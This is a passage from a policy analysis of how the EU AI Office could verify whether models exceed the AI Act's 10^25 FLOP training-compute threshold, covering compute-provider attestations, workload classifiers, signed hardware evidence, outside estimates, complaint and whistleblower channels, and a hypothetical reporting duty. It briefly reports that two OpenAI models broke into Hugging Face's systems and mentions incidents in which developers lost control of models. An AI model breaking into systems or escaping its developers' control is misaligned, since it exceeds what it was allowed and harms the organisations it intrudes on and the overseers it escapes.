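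A measured utilization would help, but the attestation would have to state how the compute provider measured it. The "GPU utilization" in Nvidia's standard monitoring data is the share of time in which the chip was doing any work. A chip can show 98% on this measure while performing 40% of the operations it is theoretically capable of. An official who put 98% into the formula instead of 40% would get 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than double the true total.

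Even if the average utilization of 50% is correct, the classification remains uncertain. The table starts from 7.0 million hours at 50% utilization, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and changes one fact at a time, on the assumption that utilization is the same for every kind of work.

| Additional fact | FLOP that count | Who could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were idle for a quarter of the hours, and the 50% covers only the rest | 9.3 × 10^24 | Compute provider |
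| The company spent 30% of the hours answering users' questions | 8.7 × 10^24 | Mainly the model provider |
| It spent those 30% generating private training text | 1.25 × 10^25 | Model provider |
| The 50% includes a full recomputation of activations | 9.3 × 10^24 | Model provider |
| Half the hours used 8-bit numbers, also at 50% of peak speed | 1.9 × 10^25 | Model provider |

An official needs to subtract idle hours only if the compute provider's average excludes them. If the provider averaged over all 7.0 million hours, subtracting the idle hours would count them twice.

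The number of hours alone can show whether a company reached the 10^25 FLOP threshold only when it is very low or very high. With fewer than about 2.3 million H100-hours, a company could not reach the threshold even with 8-bit numbers at 60% utilization. With more than about 14 million, it would pass the threshold even with 16-bit numbers at 20% utilization, if it spent all the hours on one model. Between these limits, the AI Office can use an attestation to decide which companies to question, but the answers have to come from the model provider's records.

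### Adding an independent auditor

The compute provider could pay an accounting firm to examine its statement, since international assurance standards cover statements other than financial accounts. The firm might pick a sample of days, compare the billed hours with the cluster's job logs and power readings, and check whether the customer had other accounts. This would make a careless error or a favor to a customer less likely. The AI Office would still have to trust the logs and the firm, which the compute provider pays. Auditors also tolerate small errors. An error of 5% in 7.0 million hours is 350,000 hours, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization, which could decide a borderline case.

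Cloud companies already pay outside auditors to examine their controls. NexGen Cloud (2026) announced in July that Insight Assurance, an independent accounting firm, had completed its SOC 2 Type 2 audit, which tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) gave auditors procedures for assessing controls at cloud companies that host AI. These audits cover security, privacy and compliance, but don't certify how many GPU-hours a particular customer used. They show that cloud companies will pay for an outside audit when their customers demand one, but no comparable demand exists for audited GPU-hours.

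### Telling training from inference

A compute provider could go further and state how much of a customer's use was training and how much was inference (running a finished model). *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a method for telling them apart. The provider records examples of known workloads on its own hardware and uses them to train a classifier, a program that sorts new workloads by their power use, network traffic and similar data. The provider then asks large customers to declare what they are doing, compares the declarations with the classifier's results, and follows up on uncertain cases.

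Heim and colleagues cited research in which classifiers told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They warned that researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, and that a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

Later studies considered customers who try to hide their training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once per second, including power, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 workloads on nine types of chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. They then alternated between designing disguises and improving the classifier, and tested it each time on a kind of disguise it had not seen. It caught fewer than 90% of cases for 5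 of the 20 kinds, and 43% for the hardest.

Training was hardest to detect when small amounts of it were mixed into other work. This would be expensive for a company approaching 10^25 FLOP. If it hid 7.0 million hours of training among three times as much inference, its attested total would be 28 million hours, which would itself raise questions. But Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with at most eight chips, and a run of this size uses thousands.

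They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings. This assumption is reasonable when a compute provider monitors a customer, who does not control the underlying system, but less so when a company owns its data center or the provider wants to protect the customer. An outside observer could instead measure the electric current that a chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a probe on a single Nvidia H200 and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

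*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested another method on one H200. The method records the current during permitted work and raises an alarm whenever the later signal looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on an honest initial recording. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute initial recording, the monitor no longer detected one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault.

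Even a perfect classifier would not sort compute exactly as the AI Act does. The Act's threshold includes the inference used to generate private training text and excludes the training of reward models. In the borderline case, a classifier would label the 100-billion-parameter model's 1.4 million GPU-hours of text generation as inference, so an official who subtracted all inference would get 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25.

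*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objects more broadly that total training FLOP and the split between training and inference are too coarse to catch covert AI development under an international agreement. This objection is weaker here because Article 51 bases its threshold on total training FLOP.

Ansari considers workload classification ready to deploy when customers cooperate, but not yet robust against deception. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, compute providers already use similar data to understand their customers' workloads and improve their services. No provider is known to have signed the results of such an analysis for a regulator.

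### Evidence signed by the hardware

Some AI chips contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. The chip can sign a report about its own state with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature without trusting the compute provider.

Nvidia already sells chips that produce such reports. Its Fleet Intelligence service, free to data-center operators and cloud customers, collects data on power and utilization. It also checks, daily or on demand, that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Nvidia offers these checks only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so they would not cover the H100s in the example. The signatures also do not show how many operations a chip performed or for which model. Nvidia announced the software as opt-in and customer-installed.

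Many rented chips give ordinary customers no way to obtain the manufacturer's attestation, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They propose software that identifies a chip, its type and its rough location from small timing differences. A model provider could use this software to check that it received the hardware it paid for, which would guard against one kind of error in a compute provider's statement, but the software would not show how much training took place.

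The review *Beyond Training* (2026) rates signed evidence of inference as a near-term possibility. Google and other cloud companies already sell the protected machines this would require, although Google does not offer this protection through its Gemini inference service. Ansari (2026) rates signed evidence of training as still requiring research and development. Ansari reported in April that trusted execution environments on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would.

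More directly, the chip could count its own operations. H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence if the operator is dishonest. Leading chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant metering, and it might take another four years to spread widely enough. A regulator could then add up the results as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes. Special hardware would issue a receipt for each workload, and the developer would show that the receipts accounted for the data center's whole capacity. If none of them belonged to a run above the threshold, this would prove that no such run took place there.

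Recomputing activations might make the totals hard to match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a dishonest developer could hide other work in the gap between the operations the chips perform and those the workload requires.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a cryptographic method for verifying a training run without revealing the data or the model's design. Before training, the developer would publish hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its data, starting weights and training procedure. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results while a device belonging to the auditor recorded traffic between machines. The auditor could then pick random steps and demand a mathematical proof that the developer had carried them out as declared.

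They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a large run and that a first deployable version is about 36 months away. Their design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centers. Installing the recording device would require the compute provider's permission, and a company could not apply the design to a model it had already trained.

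Researchers have developed much of the technology for verifying AI workloads with treaties in mind. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include cryptographic proof of training, four include on-chip checks, and three include rerunning declared workloads. Governments would require this evidence under such agreements, whereas a compute provider in the EU would have to agree to produce it.

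### Who would ask and who would refuse

Honest companies just below the threshold have the most reason to ask for an attestation. A model provider that calculates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and expects questions from the AI Office would benefit from independent confirmation of its computing hours. A provider that has already submitted a notification gains little, because it has accepted the stricter duties. A provider hiding a cluster would request attestations only from its other suppliers, if it requested any.

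A compute provider has few reasons to volunteer a statement. It would have to collect the records, have lawyers review the statement, and answer follow-up questions, all without payment unless the customer agreed to cover the cost. The customer's GPU-hours are also commercially sensitive, because a rival could use them to estimate the size of the next model or how much money the developer has left. If the customer consents, most of this problem disappears, since the statement can go to the AI Office as a confidential document. Without consent, the provider could breach its contract and would have to explain the disclosure to its other customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends setting out in the terms of service how a compute provider will collect, store and use such data.

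The compute provider could also be liable for mistakes. If it overstated a customer's use by 10%, the customer might face an investigation and sue. If it understated the hours, the AI Office could not fine it under the AI Act, but the compute provider might face claims under national law. A cautious lawyer would limit the letter to what the billing system recorded and disclaim any opinion on training. The model provider would risk more, because the Commission could fine it for knowingly or negligently submitting a wrong attestation in reply to a formal request.

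Commercial ties also weaken some attestations. *Governing Through the Cloud* observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at or with the largest cloud companies, and gave OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google as examples. A cloud company that owns part of a developer, or depends on it for a large share of its revenue, has a reason to protect it. Its statement may still be true, since a large cloud company that lied for one customer would risk its reputation with thousands of others. But the AI Office should give more weight to audited hours from an unrelated supplier than to a letter from one of the developer's shareholders.

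### Questioning companies that offer no attestation

The AI Office could try to overcome this reluctance by treating an attestation as supporting evidence and questioning model providers that do not offer one. It needs no new power for this, because it can already request information without suspecting an infringement. According to the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the code of practice, model providers submit the documentation meant for the AI Office only on request, so the office could invite them to include an attestation in their answer.

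Economic theory offers some support for this approach. If companies can easily prove a favorable fact, those with the best figures will do so first. Those with slightly worse figures will follow, to avoid being grouped with the rest, until observers take silence as a sign of bad news. Honest developers would then press their cloud companies for attestations, which the cloud companies might start to offer as a standard service, as they do with security audits.

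The theory assumes that every honest developer can get proof, which is not true here. Suppose that 40 developers are close enough to the threshold to deserve attention, and that 4 of them have hidden work at a second compute provider. If providers refuse to sign anything for half of the 36 honest developers, those 18 will have no attestation. The 4 dishonest developers might all get accurate attestations from their main providers. The AI Office would then question 18 honest developers and none of the dishonest ones.

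Companies that own their data centers would also have no outside company to sign an attestation, so the AI Office could not fairly treat a missing one as a sign of guilt. It could not fine a company just for lacking one either. Article 91 probably does not let the Office require a model provider to obtain a new statement from another company.

The AI Office would learn more by asking each model developer to list its compute providers and authorize them to confirm its GPU-hours directly to the office. Giving permission takes almost no effort, so a refusal would be a better reason for further questions than a missing letter. If the developer agreed but a compute provider did not answer, the office would know that the developer was not to blame. The office would still not contact any compute provider that the developer left off the list.

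## Finding models that were never notified

If a company trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and does not notify the AI Office, the Office has no reported compute figure to check. It has to notice the model, estimate its compute from public information, and decide whether to question the company. Public information is often good enough for well-known models, but those are the least likely to go unnotified. It is much worse for obscure models and those close to the threshold.

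### Estimating compute from outside

Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,700 AI models. The institute records a model's training compute if the developer has published it, and otherwise estimates it from what the developer or the press has disclosed.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows the number of parameters and training tokens, according to *Estimation*, the guide to the database. For dense models it uses the same 6 · P · D formula as the Commission, and for mixture-of-experts models it counts only the active experts. The calculation is easy for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has about 72.7 billion parameters, and Alibaba reported training it on 18 trillion tokens, which gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Outsiders cannot see how much private training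 text Alibaba generated, but text generation alone would have taken the model past the threshold only if Alibaba had generated roughly 15 trillion tokens with a model of the same size, almost as many as it trained on.

If the architecture is secret, Epoch AI looks for reports of the chips and the training time. It usually has to assume a utilization, typically between 30% and 50%. That range can change the result by a factor of 1.7, and an unknown number format can add another factor of two. Chip-hours can also be estimated from spending. For the French model Mistral Large, Epoch AI used the known training cost and the prices of the cloud company Scaleway to estimate 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

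When even these details are missing, the institute estimates a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests of a model's abilities. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that would produce the new model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

To test this method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

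Benchmark estimates also become less reliable over time. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so a curve based on older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which perform extra computation while answering and may score higher than their training compute would suggest. Most leading models in 2026 work this way, so the method is of little use for them.

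### A worked estimate: Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Comments from the company suggest that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". To estimate the compute, an outsider can divide this sum by the price of a GPU-hour and put the resulting hours into the hardware formula. The table's prices, utilization rates, H100 chips and 16-bit number format are all assumptions.

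| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| GPU-hours | 6.7 million | 15 million | 33 million |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

Epoch AI used the same comments to estimate 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The bottom of this range is barely above the threshold, and slightly more pessimistic assumptions, like those in the table's first column, put the model below it. The model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but the Commission could not prove a breach with evidence like this. The company's comments also may not have covered all the work that the Act counts, such as generating private training text.

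### When an outside estimate is enough

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three confidence ratings, each corresponding to a 90% interval. An estimate settles the classification only if its whole interval lies on one side of 10^25 FLOP. The last two columns below follow from the intervals' widths.

| Rating | 90% interval | Clearly above the threshold if the estimate exceeds | Clearly below it if the estimate is under |
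|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if this figure were 31 times too high, the true value would be 1.6 × 10^25, still above the threshold. The first row is too cautious for open-weight models with published details, because their estimates are often off by only a few percent. But a closed model with an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 and a rating of "Likely" could have used anywhere from 1.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

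The AI Office can still use a poor estimate to choose which companies to question, because it doesn't need to suspect an infringement before requesting information. But if benchmark estimates can be five times too low, the office would need to question every company with a model estimated above 2 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid missing many models over the threshold.

Physical evidence adds little. Epoch AI also tracks large data centers through satellite images and building permits. The largest it knows of, which Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10^25 operations in about ten hours. A smaller company could perform as many by renting 10,000 chips for a month in a building shared with many other customers. A satellite image would reveal neither run, but the compute provider's billing records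 would show the smaller company as a single large customer.

### How many models are above the threshold

On its page about models over 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI counts 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least that much compute. It lists another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. It labels 9 of the 33 compute estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative.

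Including some of the 33 models depends on a judgment call. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead, because the model outperformed an earlier one that had used that much compute. The Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so a model at exactly that value would not trigger it.

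The count is also out of date. The newest models on the list are from about mid-2025, and Grok 4 is missing, although Epoch AI names it elsewhere as the largest known run. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would add to that total, so the count of 33 is best treated as a minimum.

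Epoch AI can only count models it can find. For its list, it reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware, models with high leaderboard scores, and models that were downloaded often. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, describe an earlier search that also covered news in 15 languages other than English. They could not tell whether some business products, such as a chatbot service from Salesforce, ran on the seller's own model or someone else's. They also noted that companies may keep large models secret, and did not know how many had.

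Coverage is best for the largest models of the day, which are moving further above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met the criteria for its database of notable models. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP used to be among the most advanced, but that is now about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, and models that far behind get less attention on leaderboards and in the press.

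### Comparing the count with notifications

The Commission does not appear to have published how many notifications it has received. Even if it had, a total below 33 would not show that companies had broken the law. Nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list came out before 2 August 2025, so the providers of those that were on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Other models on the list may never have reached that market. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI made its estimate, probably did not.

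The two counts also use different definitions of a model. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If they came from the same large pre-training run as GPT-4o, the Commission would treat all three as one model, and one notification would cover them.

A missing notification is therefore most likely to concern a model from a new pre-training run that reached the EU market after 2 August 2025. Outsiders may find it hard to check even whether a model reached the EU market after that date. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

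### How a suspicion reaches the AI Office

The AI Office can use the same public sources as Epoch AI, and it can start asking questions without an outside complaint. Its main constraint is staff time, since the responsible unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. A training run that causes no incident and gets no press coverage would be even easier to miss.

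**Alerts from the scientific panel.** The panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under the European Commission's *Article 90* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The second ground covers a model that seems to have passed 10^25 FLOP without a notification. The panel must name a contact at the model provider and state the relevant facts and its reasons for the alert, and it can include information it gathered itself. A well-documented outside estimate of training compute could probably satisfy these requirements.

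An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's 60 members, or at least 31 experts, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the implementing rules. After an alert, the Commission informs the Board of member states and may then request information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. The European Commission lists compute measurement among the panel's fields of expertise. Its page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions a special meeting in October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but no qualified alert.

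A company that builds an AI system on someone else's model (a downstream provider) can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). It must identify the model provider, describe the facts, and explain which rules it thinks the provider broke. Article 89(2) covers any infringement of the Act, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) refers only to Articles 53 to 55, which leaves out the duty to notify in Article 52. A complainant could get around this by alleging a breach of Article 55, because those duties apply to a model above the threshold whether or not its provider has notified.

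Downstream companies seldom have the right evidence. The documentation that model providers owe them includes the number of parameters but not the training compute, so they may know P in the formula but not the number of tokens to multiply it by. They also depend on the model they would be complaining about, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Commission requires complainants to identify themselves.

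Researchers and members of the public have no equivalent channel for models. Anyone can use the AI Office's general complaint tool, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that a complaint must concern an AI system that the office supervises directly. A researcher who suspects that a model was never notified can still write to the office or to members of the scientific panel, but the Act gives such a letter no formal status.

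**Whistleblowers.** Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of a model provider can report suspected breaches through the Commission's secure online tool, anonymously if they wish. The tool launched at the end of November 2025, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission promoted it again in August 2026, along with its newer complaint channels.

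An insider may know about a second cluster, or about 10 trillion generated tokens that never appeared in the compute estimate. The AI Office is unlikely to learn such facts through any of the other channels. Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large compute clusters among possible ways to verify training compute. EU law provides for whistleblower protection but not for cluster monitoring.

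The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act extends to infringements of the Act, also protects people who work for a company's suppliers, so an employee of a compute provider could arguably be protected for reporting a customer's undeclared training run. But the directive offers little protection to an engineer in California, whom a US employer can dismiss under local law. If the AI Office follows up on a report by asking the company about a cluster known to only five people, it may expose its source. It could avoid this by asking for a list of all clusters.

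### What happens after a missed notification

Once the AI Office has enough evidence, the European Commission can designate the model, which means formally deciding that it carries systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission distinguishes between designating a model because its provider failed to notify and designating it based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

| | Failure to notify, Article 52(1) | Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) |
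|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must show | The model met the requirement for notification, normally by passing 10^25 FLOP | The model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| When the Article 55 duties start | When the model met the requirement | When the provider learns of the decision |
| Fine for not notifying | Possible | Not if the model was below the threshold |
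| Reassessment under Article 52(5) | Not available | After six months, if the provider has new reasons |

The duties start at different times because a designation for failure to notify only confirms a status the model already has, while a designation under Annex XIII creates one. A model that passes the threshold legally counts as a systemic-risk model from that moment, even if nobody knows about it.

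Suppose a model passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 September 2026 and the Commission designates it on 1 March 2027. If the Commission does so because the provider failed to notify, the provider should have been carrying out the Article 55 duties for the previous six months. It cannot do that work retroactively, so it may be fined for those breaches as well as for the missing notification. If the Commission relies on Annex XIII instead, the duties start in March, and the provider has no earlier breaches to be fined for.

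To backdate the duties, the Commission has to establish how much compute the company used to train the model. The guidelines place the burden on the provider to show that a model above the threshold is less capable than the law presumes. But that presumption applies only once the model has passed the threshold, and the Commission would normally have to prove this itself if it accused a company of failing to notify. An outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two would not be enough, so the Commission would need records from the company or a compute provider.

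The Commission does not appear to have announced either kind of designation by early December 2026. A designated model would belong on the public list of models with systemic risk, but it is unconfirmed whether that list has been published.

### Designating a model by its capabilities

If the Commission can designate a model whatever its compute, it might not need an exact figure. A recital of the Act, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, partly supports this by describing individual designation as a complement to the threshold. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, among other criteria. It also lets the Commission infer compute from estimated cost, training time or energy consumption, so an estimate like the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could form part of the case for designation.

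The Commission can also consider a model's reach. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. A provider can count its business customers far more easily than the floating-point operations used in training, and the AI Office can check the number against sales records. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has 12,000 such users, the Commission could consider designating it without asking how much synthetic data the provider generated.

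Capabilities are also closer to what the legislators cared about. Erben and colleagues observe that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now gain abilities through synthetic data and extra computation when a model is used. A small model that learned from a much larger one can be very capable while its own compute stays below 10^25 FLOP, because the larger model's training does not count. Even perfect records from a compute provider would not lead to a notification for such a model, so the Commission would have to designate it under Annex XIII.

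But designation by capability takes more work than comparing a number with a threshold. The Commission has to gather evidence on each model, choose which evaluations to trust, and defend its conclusion if the company goes to court. In October 2025 it presented six studies by outside experts on how to classify models, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities (European Commission, 2025). The studies are not binding, and the Commission would still have to justify using a particular test.

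The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises each year, because the guidelines define them by comparison with the most advanced models of the time. A company that trained an ordinary model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could reasonably argue that the model was far less capable than the leading ones. The Commission would then struggle to designate the model by its capabilities, even though the company broke the law by not notifying. The harm from missing that model would probably be small, because the company might have won the same argument under Article 52(2) if it had notified. The main harm would be that other companies could conclude they can safely ignore the notification rule.

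For a powerful model, the main problem is timing. A notification can be due months before anyone can test the model, but designation by capability normally has to wait until there is something to evaluate, and in practice often until the model is on the market. If a company hides a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the AI Office may be able to designate the finished model within weeks of its release, but it will have missed the early warning that a notification would have given.

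## What a reporting duty on compute providers would add

If compute providers had to report their largest customers, the AI Office could learn of an undeclared training run when the developer booked the chips, months before there was a model to test. No EU law requires this. The likely effects of such a duty best show what the AI Office loses by relying on developers' papers, voluntary statements and public estimates.

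### The know-your-customer proposal

"Know your customer" rules require banks to identify their customers, find out who owns them, and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States apply similar rules to compute providers. A provider would use its billing records to add up each customer's compute, with warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold set by the government. It would have to verify the customer's identity and owners, ask in general terms what the chips were for, and look into any subletting. It would cut off access if the customer reached the threshold before these checks were complete.

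Compute providers would keep records on all these customers but report only those with a high-risk profile, such as unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern. The EU would need different reporting criteria, because a company with well-known owners and no foreign ties can still owe a notification. Compute providers would therefore have to report every customer above a certain size. They would not need to deny anyone service, because the AI Act does not forbid training a large model.

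In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Egan and six colleagues later suggested that compute providers confirm that developers comply with compute-reporting thresholds, a use closer to the EU's needs. The United States planned to require reports from both developers and compute providers under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, though compute providers would have reported only on foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Similar measures appear in proposals for international AI agreements. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include reporting of compute usage and two include customer checks by compute providers.

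### A possible EU version

The duty described here is an invented example, with numbers chosen to suit the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It would apply to any company that operates at least 200 H100 chips, or other AI chips with the same combined peak speed, and has a data center in the EU or sells cloud services there. It would also cover chips that the company uses itself, so that a developer could not avoid the duty by buying its own hardware.

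A compute provider would have to file a report once a customer had booked or used 2 million H100-hours within 12 months. An hour on a chip with twice the H100's peak speed would count as two. The trigger is in hours because the provider usually doesn't know the utilization. It is low enough that a customer that stays below it and rents from only one provider cannot pass the Act's compute threshold within the year, even with 8-bit numbers at 60% utilization.

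The compute provider would send its first report within two weeks of signing the contract, the same period that model providers have for a notification. The report would contain:

- the customer's legal name, company number and owners, and any company to which it sublets the chips;
- the type and number of chips, the period booked, and the location of the data center;
- the largest number of chips connected in one cluster, which helps to distinguish a large training run from many small jobs.

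Every three months, the compute provider would report the hours actually used. It would also keep each customer's records for five years, the basic period in which the Commission can impose a fine. The compute provider would have to answer the AI Office's questions about a named customer even if that customer had stayed below the trigger.

The AI Office would group the reports by ownership, add up the hours from all compute providers, and convert the total into a range of possible training compute. It could ignore customers whose whole range was below 10^25 FLOP. For the others, it would look for a notification and send the company an Article 91 request if there was none. It could then check the answer against the suppliers it already knew about.

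Some customers would try to stay below the trigger. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in one day, and Egan and Heim describe how people responded by splitting transactions across days and accounts. A developer would need at least four compute providers to hide 7.0 million H100-hours within a year. Splitting a training run this way would be slow and expensive, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Generating synthetic text is much easier to split, since each chip can work alone. The AI Office would therefore need to be able to ask about smaller customers.

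The AI Office would also need to know which compute providers exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 800 H100s for a year, so a compute provider missing from the AI Office's list could easily host one.

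### Three cases

The three companies in the table are invented. Each uses H100s with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, but the AI Office does not know this. Its range therefore runs from 16-bit numbers at 20% utilization to 8-bit numbers at 60%.

| Case | True training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Range the hours allow (FLOP) | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model far above the threshold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 35 million | 2.5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
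| Model declared at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 million | 5.5 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Model whose developer stays silent | 3.0 × 10^25 | 21 million | 1.5 × 10^25 to 9.0 × 10^25 | No |

The first company notifies the Commission in January that it is about to train a model far above the threshold. At about the same time, its compute provider reports that the company has booked 15,000 chips for 14 weeks. The booking is consistent with the notification, but the report adds little, because the company already accepts the Article 55 duties and the AI Office could have requested the contract from it. The office gets confirmation somewhat sooner, but detection and the burden of proof do not change. The report would be more useful if the company had booked about twice as much compute (70 million chip-hours), because the office could then ask whether it was training a second large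 model.

The second company trained the 100-billion-parameter model from the borderline case. It rented 6.3 million hours from one compute provider for training and 1.4 million from another to generate private training text. When the AI Office asks about the model, the company leaves out the compute used to generate the text and declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Without a reporting duty, it can support this figure with the first provider's invoices, which match it at 40% utilization. With the duty, the first provider reports the 6.3 million hours automatically. The second stays below the reporting trigger, so the AI Office finds it only by asking the compute providers on its list about this customer.

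The Commission would still have to prove that the model passed the threshold. The company could claim that it used the extra 1.4 million hours to answer users' questions, and the AI Office would need its job logs to check. But if the AI Office had formally asked for a list of all suppliers, the company's answer would have been incomplete, and the Commission could fine the company for that without establishing the model's training compute. The duty would make the omission much easier to prove.

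The third company trains a model for industrial customers and publishes nothing about it. Without a reporting duty, the AI Office might learn about the model from an employee or a business customer, probably after its release. With the duty, the compute provider reports that the company booked 10,000 chips for about three months. If the company doesn't notify the AI Office, the Office can write to it while the model is still training. The Office also has much better evidence, because the booking comes to 21 million H100-hours, which is enough for more than 10^25 FLOP even at 20% utilization if the company used them all for one model. To show that it didn't, the company would need logs showing that it divided the hours among several models.

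The duty would add most in this third case, but only if the company rents its chips from a compute provider that complies. If the company owns its chips, it would have to report its own use, and a company that conceals a model can also conceal its chips. If it rents them from a compute provider with no business in the EU, the AI Office would receive no report.

### Objections and replies

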